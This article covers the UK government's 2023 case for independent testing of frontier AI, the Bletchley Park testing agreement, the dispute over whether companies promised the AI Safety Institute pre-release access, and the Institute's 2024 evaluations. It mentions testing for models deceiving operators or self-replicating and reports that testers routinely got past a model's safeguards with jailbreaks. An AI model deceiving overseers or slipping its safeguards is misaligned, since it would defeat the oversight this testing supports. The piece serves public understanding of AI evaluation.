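# The UK government's position that AI companies should not mark their own homework, and the testing access promised at Bletchley Park

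## What Sunak said in October 2023 and the argument behind it

In autumn 2023 the British government argued that the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence should not be the only judges of its safety. It set up the state-run AI Safety Institute to test new models and asked the companies to give the institute access to them before release. No British law required the companies to agree, and none does at the end of 2026.

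Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, explained the position at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, six days before governments and company heads met at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it. "We should not rely on them marking their own homework," he concluded, using a British idiom for assessing one's own work. The government published an analysis of the risks the same day, and Sunak described the worst of them: easier chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and, in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", loss of human control over AI. He told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, but said leaders had a responsibility to act when the biggest developers were themselves warning of such risks.

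The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the government team that became the Institute, had already used the phrase in September, when it called for a "neutral third party" to develop the tests. On 25 October the think tank IPPR used it to criticise the government in *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023), warning that relying too much on self-regulation would leave powerful corporations to mark their own homework. Ministers and many of their critics therefore shared the complaint but disagreed about the remedy.

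### The companies, the Taskforce and the Institute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* estimated that the most capable ones in 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds to develop. A few well-resourced organisations built the best of them. The three that mattered most to the British plans were OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, also American; and Google DeepMind, based in London.

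In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to what it then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the team was to invest in infrastructure and public service procurement and build "sovereign" national capabilities, with safety as one aim among several. By the summer, safety had become the main aim. On 12 June Sunak, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), presented the £100 million as funding for AI safety and announced that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Six days later the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, the Taskforce's chair.

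The companies' promises were vague. The Next Web, in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), pointed out that nobody had made clear what the companies would share. It also saw a risk that, without a legal framework, they would influence how the government approached the safety of their products. Because the promise was of "early or priority access", a company could keep it by giving priority access to a model that was already on sale.

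The Taskforce started almost from nothing. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had roughly 1,500 civil servants but, when Hogarth arrived in June, only one frontier AI researcher. By September Hogarth reported that the team had more than 50 years of collective experience and that the companies had committed to "deep model access". In his Royal Society speech Sunak said the companies had already trusted the UK with privileged access.

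Officials were still negotiating access agreements with the three companies on 8 November, when Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, spoke to MPs in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). These agreements set the terms on which a developer lets the government use an unreleased model. Clifford called them hugely complex because they touch on commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Some access had already begun, in the form in which the public would use the models. The government had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run and alter it. Clifford said testers need a model in whatever form the public will get it, so they can test a chatbot as a chatbot but need to test the full model if anyone will be able to download it.

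On 2 November, the last day of the summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and below called "the Institute"). Its staff would test frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four things to test. One is whether a model would help somebody do harm, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry. Another is damage to society, such as bias and manipulation, which the testers would study before release and again afterwards, using usage data and incident reports. At Bletchley the researchers demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user's cues suggested a working-class background. The third is a model's safeguards, which the testers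 would attack to find out how they fail. The fourth is abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or replicating without human help.

The same document states that the Institute was not a regulator and that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. The Institute would not designate any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Its research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", which only the companies could give.

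### The arguments against self-testing

Sunak ran several arguments together in a few sentences, and they are of quite different kinds.

One of Sunak's reasons was that competition gives developers an incentive to build the best models quickest. Clifford gave the MPs an example. OpenAI finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, then spent six months testing it, mostly in-house with a few outside contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible, but possible only because OpenAI was then the one significant company offering a chat interface on top of a large language model. By late 2023 it had rivals, and each month of testing delayed the product's release to customers. He argued that the commercial pressure to release the next model early would be very large. His forecast rests on a single case, but the mechanism is simple and does not require anyone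 at the company to be careless or dishonest.

A second argument is that, as Sunak said, even developers do not always fully understand what their models could become capable of. Clifford said more precisely that more investment reliably produces more capable systems, but neither the government nor the developers can say in advance what a given system will be able to do, particularly in specific domains. Taken alone, this is a reason for more testing by anyone competent, not for testing by the state in particular. In June 2023 the state had one researcher and understood much less than the companies did. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who appeared beside Clifford, gave the committee a reason for the state to be involved, which was that the science of evaluation was so young that the case for publicly funding it was extremely high.

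The case for government testing is strongest on national security. To find out whether a model would help someone plan a biological attack, a tester has to know what such an attack involves and which parts of it are hard, and governments keep that knowledge secret. Clifford said private companies do not know enough about the most extreme threats to do this testing adequately. The Taskforce had put the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board. Because of this secrecy, British testers also wanted what Clifford called logging-free access, so that the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of a model.

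Sunak's last argument was that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". A consultancy would not answer to the public that bears the risk, even if it tested models as well as any government laboratory.

Two scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* disputed the premise that only developers were testing AI systems. Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, said that AI companies hire external consultants. Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, said that many public organisations and research laboratories around the world test AI systems and scrutinise their developers' claims. They were right that developers were not the only testers. The Taskforce's September report mentions that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had evaluated systems for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.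 But hiring a consultant does not remove the conflict of interest, because the company chooses the consultant and need not choose the same one again. Wheeler did not suggest otherwise, and wanted external evaluation to be a required part of an approvals process for releasing models. She added that governments have a conflict of their own, visible in a speech that promised both to make AI safe and to keep the UK attractive to the industry.

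### What kind of examiner the arguments call for

If the problem is that companies lack knowledge, the solution is a team of government testers who have it. A developer has some reason to welcome these testers, since they can find dangers that its own staff cannot, and it would rather learn of a serious flaw before release than after. A voluntary arrangement could then work well enough.

Addressing the conflict of interest requires an examiner whom the company cannot turn away and who has enough time to do the work. If competition tempts a company to cut its own testing short, it will also tempt the company to keep outside testers waiting, or to give them a few days with a model when they need weeks. Companies with more to hide also have more reason to refuse access. Sunak's point about legitimacy goes further, because if only the state has the authority to protect the public, it presumably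 needs some way to act on a bad result.

The Institute of November 2023 met the first of these needs but not the others. It had money, recruits and contact with the intelligence agencies, but no right of access to companies' models and no say over their release. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pressed Clifford on the pledge that companies had just made at the summit, he replied that it was not a law and that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had made it in good faith. An outside tester without powers still helps counter a company's conflict of interest for as long as the company lets it in, because a company that knows others have examined its model will find it harder to overstate how safe the model is.

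### The refusal to "rush to regulate"

Immediately after the homework passage, Sunak said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." He gave two reasons. The first, which he called a point of principle, was that innovation was a hallmark of the British economy and the government would always have a presumption to encourage it rather than stifle it. The second was that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead build its own ability to evaluate models.

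He expanded on this under questioning the same day. City A.M., in *Rishi Sunak* (2023), reported him as saying that Britain tends to get regulation right, with a proportionate approach based on principles, and that its strength in technology, life sciences and financial services was the result. He wanted to "first build the understanding", then move to "something more practical down the line". At the close of the summit, according to Data Center Dynamics in *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world says Sunak*, he added that "legislation takes time, and we need to move faster". But LBC, in *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), reported that he thought "binding requirements" would probably be needed in the end.

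The CBI (2023), the employers' organisation, welcomed Sunak's refusal to rush. So did Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, though his reason was in some tension with Sunak's. Tayyar Madabushi thought it premature to legislate against existential threats because researchers disagreed about whether such threats existed.

Kieran Zucker, who works on machine learning in health at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that Sunak had said AI firms should not be trusted to mark their own homework, "yet seems content to continue to allow this to happen anyway". He said the proposals would identify problems over time but contained no mechanism to limit the harm. He was as concerned about the narrower AI tools already on sale, in medicine and elsewhere, as about frontier models. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), the philosopher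 Carissa Véliz recommended that politicians read *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the book about how America came to regulate its car makers, as proof that no industry can regulate itself. Carsten Jung of IPPR, quoted in the Morning Star, welcomed the speech and agreed that companies should not mark their own homework. He wanted national supervisors with democratic accountability, "not just a high-level scientific body", to do the marking.

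The government gave all of them the same answer Sunak had already given, that it must understand the technology before it legislates. Two academics directly criticised that argument. Anthony Cohn, of the University of Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, agreed that regulation was hard to get right but concluded that the work should therefore start at once. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the government was overstating its ignorance, given how much research already existed on AI's workings and risks. He cited as a precedent the European Data Protection Directive of 1995, which set rules for automated decisions long before modern AI existed by stating what society expected and leaving the technology to comply.

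Sunak's argument works well against a law that defines what a safe model is. Nobody could have drafted such a law with confidence in 2023, and the Institute's founders admitted that their own tests might miss what a model can do. The argument is much weaker against a law that only requires developers to give testers access, since such a law need not specify what the testers will find. Sunak did not consider this narrower option in the speech. The argument from speed is stronger, because Clifford expected the next generation of models in 2024, before Parliament was likely to finish a bill. But ministers could have started testing on a voluntary basis while drafting the bill.

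The government did not include an AI bill in the King's Speech of 7 November, which set out its programme for the coming session of Parliament. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, pointed out that the next chance to introduce one would not come until 2025. Mian defended the omission by saying that existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and competition, had not shown that they lacked powers. He conceded that there had been a gap in frontier safety and presented the Institute as the way to fill it, which left the most powerful models with an official tester but no regulator of their own.

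Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey welcomed the Institute. He suggested judging it by whether it got access to the AI that companies were developing in the United States, China and elsewhere, whether it could evaluate that AI quickly, and whether its findings influenced what the companies then deployed.

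## What was agreed at Bletchley Park

The Institute's access to new models depended on what the companies had promised at Bletchley Park, and the official accounts of that promise differ. Of the six main accounts, all dated between 2 and 9 November 2023, five describe an agreement on testing models before release. The sixth, the chair's statement, is the UK's published record of the session at which the companies were supposed to have agreed, and it contains no promise by any company to give the UK a model.

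In his closing speech on 2 November, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He said it was based on "a series of principles which set out the responsibilities we share". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which was the closest he came to describing a promise to Britain in particular. He did not say how much deeper the access would go, or whether he meant every company present or only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had offered access in June.

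The same day's press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, opens by saying that countries and companies "have agreed a ground-breaking plan". The paragraphs that explain the plan are more modest. They say the two sides "recognised" that both have a crucial role in testing, and agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing happens. Sunak called this a "historic agreement" and repeated that companies should not mark their own homework, "as many of them agree". But Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the same release that "voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability".

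### The text of the chair's statement

The principles Sunak mentioned are in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement. According to its main sentence, the leaders of eleven governments (counting the European Union as one) and of ten named companies "have recognised the importance of" governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. The participants also "acknowledged", "noted" and "welcomed" various things and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice. The statement contains no form of the words "agree", "commit" or "access". The Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, a news report from that day, fairly described the result as an agreement on the principle that models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment.

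The statement names no model and sets no date by which a company should hand one over. The only deadline is one the UK set for itself, to have the Institute's testing process ready for the models due in 2024. Developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" and to find technical means of reducing the risks. They were more or less doing this already.

The statement lists external testing among the duties of governments, which "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed within their own countries, in accordance with local law. Most of the ten companies were American, but Google DeepMind was in London and Mistral AI, a start-up, was in France. Read literally, the statement makes the British government responsible for seeing that somebody tests Google DeepMind's models, and the US government responsible for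 OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Britain would receive the American results because governments planned to share them with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

A further sentence protects the right of governments to look after their own citizens when a foreign model is deployed in their country. The UK could therefore ask an American company for a model before release, but the text did not oblige the company to agree. The company could also fairly read the document as giving the job of testing to the US government.

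### What Parliament heard

On 8 November, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry that the companies had agreed to "work with Governments, including national security actors" to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. He expected those models in 2024. His account is much firmer than the chair's statement on what the companies would do and when. It is also narrower, because the statement covers harms to society as well as extreme risks.

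Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to give full access. He referred her to the second day's statement, which he said showed that the companies "agree to provide access" of the kind testers would need to look for extreme national security risks before release. The statement has no such sentence. Perhaps he was describing what he thought it implied, since nobody can test a model without some access to it. In his next answer, he called the deal non-binding and conceded that the companies could "renege".

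On 9 November Paul Scully, a junior minister at DSIT, reported to Parliament in a written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023). He wrote that participating companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. He also welcomed "commitments" the companies had made at the summit to co-operate with the Institute so that it could test their frontier models before deployment. This is the clearest official written claim that the companies had made commitments to the Institute, but Scully did not quote or cite any document containing them.

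His superior, the Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan, went further in the Commons that day. Donelan (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, spoke of "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment" and assured MPs that such testing would cover the models expected within six months. Matt Rodda, replying for Labour, asked how the government would compel a new company to join a voluntary scheme, and whether anything could stop an existing member from leaving. Donelan named no mechanism, but answered that the agreement was "monumental" and that a law would have taken about a year, by which time the next models would be out.

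Claims about the agreement became stronger in the following weeks, though its text had not changed. On 28 November Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee that the largest AI labs had all agreed to "hand over" their safety plans and their models for the government to evaluate (*Large language models*, 2023). The Bishop of Leeds, a member of the committee, asked what sanction there was for a business that declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the business might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate, and quickly.

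In mid-December Donelan told MPs, in a further session of *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement". She also said that the Institute had evaluated some existing models but none of the next generation, because those were not ready. The companies therefore had not yet had to keep their promise when ministers made these claims.

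### Ten names, nine companies and no China

The chair's statement lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford told MPs there were nine and that all of them had signed up. The totals almost certainly differ because the statement lists Google DeepMind separately from its owner, Google. Clifford counted seven companies that had already agreed voluntary safety commitments with the White House, plus Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

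On the day of the summit he had written of "eight major AI companies" in a post that Infosecurity Magazine reproduced, and the magazine's own list leaves out xAI. Later in the same hearing he said that "seven very large corporations" were having to give access to their models. These discrepancies are minor individually, but they seem very unlikely to have arisen if the companies had signed a contract, because anyone could have counted the signatures.

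Clifford wanted the list to grow. He said that anyone building a model so close to the frontier that its abilities were unknown when it was trained ought to be party to "that agreement or something like it".

No Chinese company was on the list and the Chinese government was not in the session. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's general statement on AI risk, the day before, and some press reports took China's absence from the testing agreement as a refusal. Clifford said there had been no disagreement. The second day had two tracks. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, who agreed to commission a scientific report on AI. Sunak chaired the other, on testing, which the UK government had always intended for like-minded countries only.

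Clifford gave two reasons for this. The first was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, which put them "in two separate universes". The second was security. He called the proposed testing "quite intrusive", and the countries in the room had a long history of security co-operation with each other but not with China. He thought Chinese models were unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, though he hoped the standards might converge. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the commercial separation could change. If it did, people in Britain would be using powerful models from companies that had made no promises to the Institute.

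### The access the government wanted

Clifford described his rule, that testers should get a model in the form the public would get, as a minimum. He thought that in many cases the companies themselves would say it did not go far enough. Fine-tuning makes the rule more demanding than it first sounds. It means giving a finished model further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as recipes or biology, and OpenAI had announced two days before the hearing that it was making this easier for customers. A model that refuses dangerous requests as a chatbot may behave differently after fine-tuning, so Clifford said that if customers can fine-tune a model, testers must be able to do so too. By the same rule, the government did not yet need the leading companies' model weights, because the public would not get them either.

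Testing before release matters most for open models, which anyone can download. Clifford reported that opponents of open release consider it irreversible, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, an examiner who finds a serious danger in a chatbot a week after launch can still ask the company to fix it or switch it off.

The rule against logging came up when Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative MP, asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests. Clifford explained that ChatGPT did not carry anything over from one session to the next. Without the rule, though, a developer could keep the testers' questions and use them to build a later model.

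He described this as part of "the agreements that we have" with the companies, but officials were still negotiating those agreements, and only with the three companies that had offered access in June. By his account, then, nine companies had agreed to testing before release, and the government was working out the practical terms with three of them.

The UK government was equally tentative in the paper that launched the Institute. It noted that the leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, and wrote, "We will seek that these companies will also provide access for the Institute". It wanted "unhindered safety evaluations", and it wanted companies to act on the results where governments identified risks. No official account specified how long before release the Institute would receive a model, or whether a company would have to wait for the results before releasing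 it.

Even generous terms would not have addressed some risks. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful models, called the agreement "a step in the right direction" but warned against relying only on tests before deployment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the group argued that a model can leak before release, that some would be dangerous while still in the laboratory, and that users can add or discover abilities after release. The last point is a reason to continue testing released models, which the chair's statement also supports.

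### The dispute over whether there was a commitment

The ambiguity caused little dispute until spring 2024, when Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the Institute their models to test before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that leading labs and governments had "committed" to work together on such testing, and that the commitments seemed to have fallen through. Others accused the companies outright of breaking a promise, and sceptics responded by asking where the companies had made it.

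Those who doubt that the companies promised access rely mainly on the documents. No published text contains a promise by any company to submit a model to the UK, and the drafters of the chair's statement seem to have deliberately avoided including one. Sunak also had an obvious interest in describing the summit's results generously, because he had staked a good deal on it.

The companies' statements at the time fit this reading. The UK government had published comments from seven company leaders with its announcement of the Institute. All seven were supportive, but none promised to provide a model before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to "working with the Institute", and Nick Clegg of Meta offered help in developing benchmarks. Three days after the summit, Anthropic published its own account, *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023). The company wrote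 approvingly that the Institute's experts had already been privately testing models from several labs, including its own. It described the Bletchley Declaration and the planned scientific report, but did not mention an agreement on testing before release.

The evidence for a commitment is that many people in government described one, several of them to Parliament, and the companies did not publicly deny it. They must have known what ministers were saying about them. If it was false, they could have corrected it before anyone accused them of bad faith.

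This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company negotiating an access agreement with the British government had little to gain from contradicting the Prime Minister in public, and might have expected the agreement to settle the matter. Still, the silence predictably led people to rely on the ministers' version. Greg Clark had chaired the hearing at which Clifford admitted that the companies could walk away. Yet in April 2024, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), he asked Donelan to confirm that the Institute had had access to the next models, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He later told UKAuthority that the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the Institute.

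Well-informed outsiders also disagreed on the details. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, dates the commitment to before the summit and attributes it to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Clifford's evidence is the best reason to think that the companies agreed to something. He had dealt with them directly, he spoke within a week of the event, and he described a specific undertaking about a specific generation of models. He was also frank about its weaknesses, which he would have played down if he were only trying to promote the summit. But he was one party to the deal describing what the other had promised, and when Butler pressed him on access, he cited a document that does not mention access.

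Most likely, the companies gave a general assurance that they would co-operate with government testing before release, and left the terms to separate access agreements that were still unfinished. If so, a company that released its next model without offering the Institute any chance to test it would have broken the promise Clifford understood it to have made, but not any published commitment. A company that offered a few days' access to a chatbot could have claimed to have kept its promise.

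## The 2024 reports of slow access and the government's reply

In early 2024, the Institute was trying to turn a general assurance into tests. By 5 February it had 23 technical researchers, and its chair announced in *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) that they had begun testing models from "leading AI companies" before release. The announcement did not name the models or the companies. The next day, a summary by the trade body techUK, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples without giving a source.

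Later that week the Financial Times reported that the companies were growing impatient. According to Gale's (2024) summary of the article for China Daily, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the Institute found a fault, and they urged it to work faster. People close to the companies also pointed out that no law obliged a company to change or delay a product because of a test. MSPoweruser's account of the article, *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, adds that the companies asked which tests the Institute was running.

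These were fair questions, since a developer planning a launch needs to know whether an outside test will take three days or six weeks. In their replies, neither Hogarth nor a government spokesperson said how much time companies should allow. Hogarth wrote on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to government testing and that the Institute was "putting that into practice". The spokesperson said the Institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and would expect them to deal with any risks before launch.

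According to MSPoweruser, the Financial Times's sources also said that the Institute was testing existing and unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra. The testers focused on misuse, especially cyber-attacks, and drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. Government contracts showed spending on tests for "jailbreaking" (wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards) and "spear-phishing" (fraudulent emails aimed at a particular victim). Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the Institute. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

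### Politico's report in April

On 17 April, Greg Clark asked Donelan about the access agreed at Bletchley and whether developers had changed any model at the Institute's request. According to Hansard, she replied that the Institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment. She would not say which ones, because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". Her answer would have been true even if the Institute had tested only one unreleased model from one company. She expected developers to act where testers found risks, but did not say whether any had done so.

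Politico reported shortly afterwards that access was not much better than that. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Google DeepMind had given the Institute pre-release access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then publicly available, without giving the Institute any time to test it.

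*RobertM's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, includes passages of the article that are a little more careful than the newsletter. Citing four people close to the matter, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given the Institute access to them. Anthropic had "yet to allow" a test before release but was discussing with the Institute how such tests might work. The complaint about OpenAI and Meta therefore concerned models that they could still have handed over before release. Another summary, Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*, reported only that the Institute had not yet managed "extensive" testing before deployment.

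A commenter in the LessWrong thread disputed the whole story, saying that people at the Institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately called the article "very wrong" and said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. This is anonymous hearsay, and the commenter offered no document, explaining that information about unreleased models is secret. The claim is somewhat plausible, because techUK had named Anthropic in February. But in June, Hersey (2024) reported for the news service MLex, in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, that the Institute was understood to have received models only from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that Anthropic had just supplied one. Politico was therefore probably right about OpenAI and Meta, and may have been right about Anthropic.

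### The companies' reasons

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". His remark is compatible with the chair's statement, which recorded an ambition but did not specify a method.

The difficulty of testing models before release was also real. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* finally gave estimates of how long its three levels of test took. Automated tests took a few days to run, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, staff could spend a week or two on prompts and attacks designed for that model. The most thorough tests, which might compare how well people did a task with and without the model's help, could take several weeks. A company that finishes a model two weeks before launch has time for the first level and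 perhaps some of the second. Still, Google DeepMind had evidently managed to provide access, and the difficulty was a better reason to start early than to release Claude 3 without any government test.

Meta's spokesperson raised a different objection, arguing that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute, the American government's equivalent body.

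This reason would have surprised anyone who had listened to British ministers since November, but of all the companies' reasons it fits the chair's statement best, because the statement left each government to arrange the testing of its own country's models. Google DeepMind, the only company that Politico said had given access, was also the only one that the statement left to Britain. The weakness in Meta's case is that Clegg claimed a relationship with the US institute but did not say that he had given it a model to test. The British and US governments had also agreed that April to make their institutes' testing compatible, so a company had less reason to fear having to repeat the whole process.

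The newsletter reported that unnamed staff at other companies worried about leaking trade secrets and slowing down releases. The Bletchley text makes no exception for either concern. The access agreements existed partly to protect secrets, and the access was usually narrow. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, testers generally sent prompts to a model through an API, the interface through which other software uses it, and could not inspect the training data. Testers would mainly have learned that a model existed, what it could do and roughly when it would come out.

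The text did not require anyone to wait for results, so a company could have handed over a model and still released it on the planned day. The objection about delay was also the most damaging to the companies, because Sunak had argued that competition would tempt them to put speed ahead of testing, and people inside the industry were now giving speed as a reason. The Center for AI Safety took the episode as a strong signal that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests.

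### What the government would confirm

Over the next few weeks ministers and officials described progress in general terms. On 9 May Viscount Camrose told the House of Lords in a written answer that the Institute would publish findings where appropriate, after considering whether they contained proprietary, sensitive or national security information (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

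On 20 May the Institute published its first results, from tests of five already public models, which it identified only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders could not tell whose models they were, or whether the Institute had tested the latest versions. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and several showed PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology.

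Hogarth's next report, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), came out at the same time. In it he wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment and promised to share more in due course. His only example was one unnamed "frontier model", which the Chancellor had already mentioned in the Budget. In February, Hogarth had written of several models from several companies. He may not have been listing every model tested, but his example did not contradict Politico.

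Three days later Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister at DSIT, gave MPs a much more modest account of Bletchley than Donelan had in November. According to Hansard's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he said only that leaders and companies had accepted in principle that governments should play a part in testing the leading models.

In its report of 28 May, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the reported difficulties "if accurate, a major concern" and asked the government for more information. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reproduces the request. The committee wanted to know which models the Institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had made changes as a result, or had declined to make changes when asked. Finally, it asked the government to list the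 models that the Institute had been unable to get, and to name any developer that had refused access and give that developer's justification. DSIT did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide.

This was the committee's last report before the general election, and the answer came from the new Labour government. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025) dates the answer to 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the request. According to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the lawyer Tom Whittaker for the firm Burges Salmon, the Institute was working with multiple developers, but the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Ministers also intended to give the Institute a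 basis in law. The summary does not mention any developer refusing access or making changes.

Outsiders therefore could not check either side's account. To settle the dispute about a particular model, they would have needed to know when the Institute received it and in what form, and only the Institute and the developer could tell them. Politico had to rely on anonymous sources, and ministers' statements were so general that almost any amount of testing would have made them true. A company that had co-operated in confidence got no public credit for it, and the same confidentiality could hide another company's refusal.

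Some of this secrecy was reasonable. A company can have good reason to keep a model's existence secret before launch, and a detailed account of how a model helps with biological weapons should probably stay secret for good. But these reasons do not explain why the government could not say, months after a model had gone on sale, whether the Institute had tested it before launch. This may be partly because testing was voluntary. If the Institute embarrassed a company by naming it, it would still need that company's consent to test its next model.

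### The tests made public later in 2024

Companies could disclose tests of their own models, and Anthropic did so in June. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it revealed that the Institute had tested the model beforehand, which Hersey called "a rare move". The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's statement that the Institute had tested a "near-final" version and shared its results with the American institute. The post's author guessed that the testers had only the shallowest kind of access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic had provided access about three months after releasing Claude 3, so the practical obstacles could be overcome.

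The first detailed public account concerned an upgraded version of the same model, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The British and American institutes tested it separately, compared their findings, and published a summary on 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They later published a similar account, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, about a model that OpenAI released on 5 December. In both cases the testers gave their findings to the developer before the launch. They said they had access for a "limited period" but did not say how many days.

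Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. According to the technical report on the Anthropic model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the testers' software sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a command, the software runs it on an isolated computer and returns the result, and the model outputs another command. This continues until the model succeeds or runs out of time. Staff first tried each test on a practice set, corrected any faults that were holding the model back, and then ran the full set.

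The table shows each main score beside the best older model's score in the same comparison. The figures are success rates, except in the last row, where 100% is the greatest improvement humans had achieved.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
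| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

Neither model was a dramatic advance by these measures, and the institutes warned that the smaller differences might be within the margin of error. The clearest new ability was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model in the comparison had. In biology, the American testers found the Anthropic model well below human experts on most research questions, though it sometimes beat them when it had specialist software. The British testers published nothing on biology for either model. Both teams could get round the Anthropic model's safeguards, and the British team could do so "routinely". The published work on o1 did not cover safeguards.

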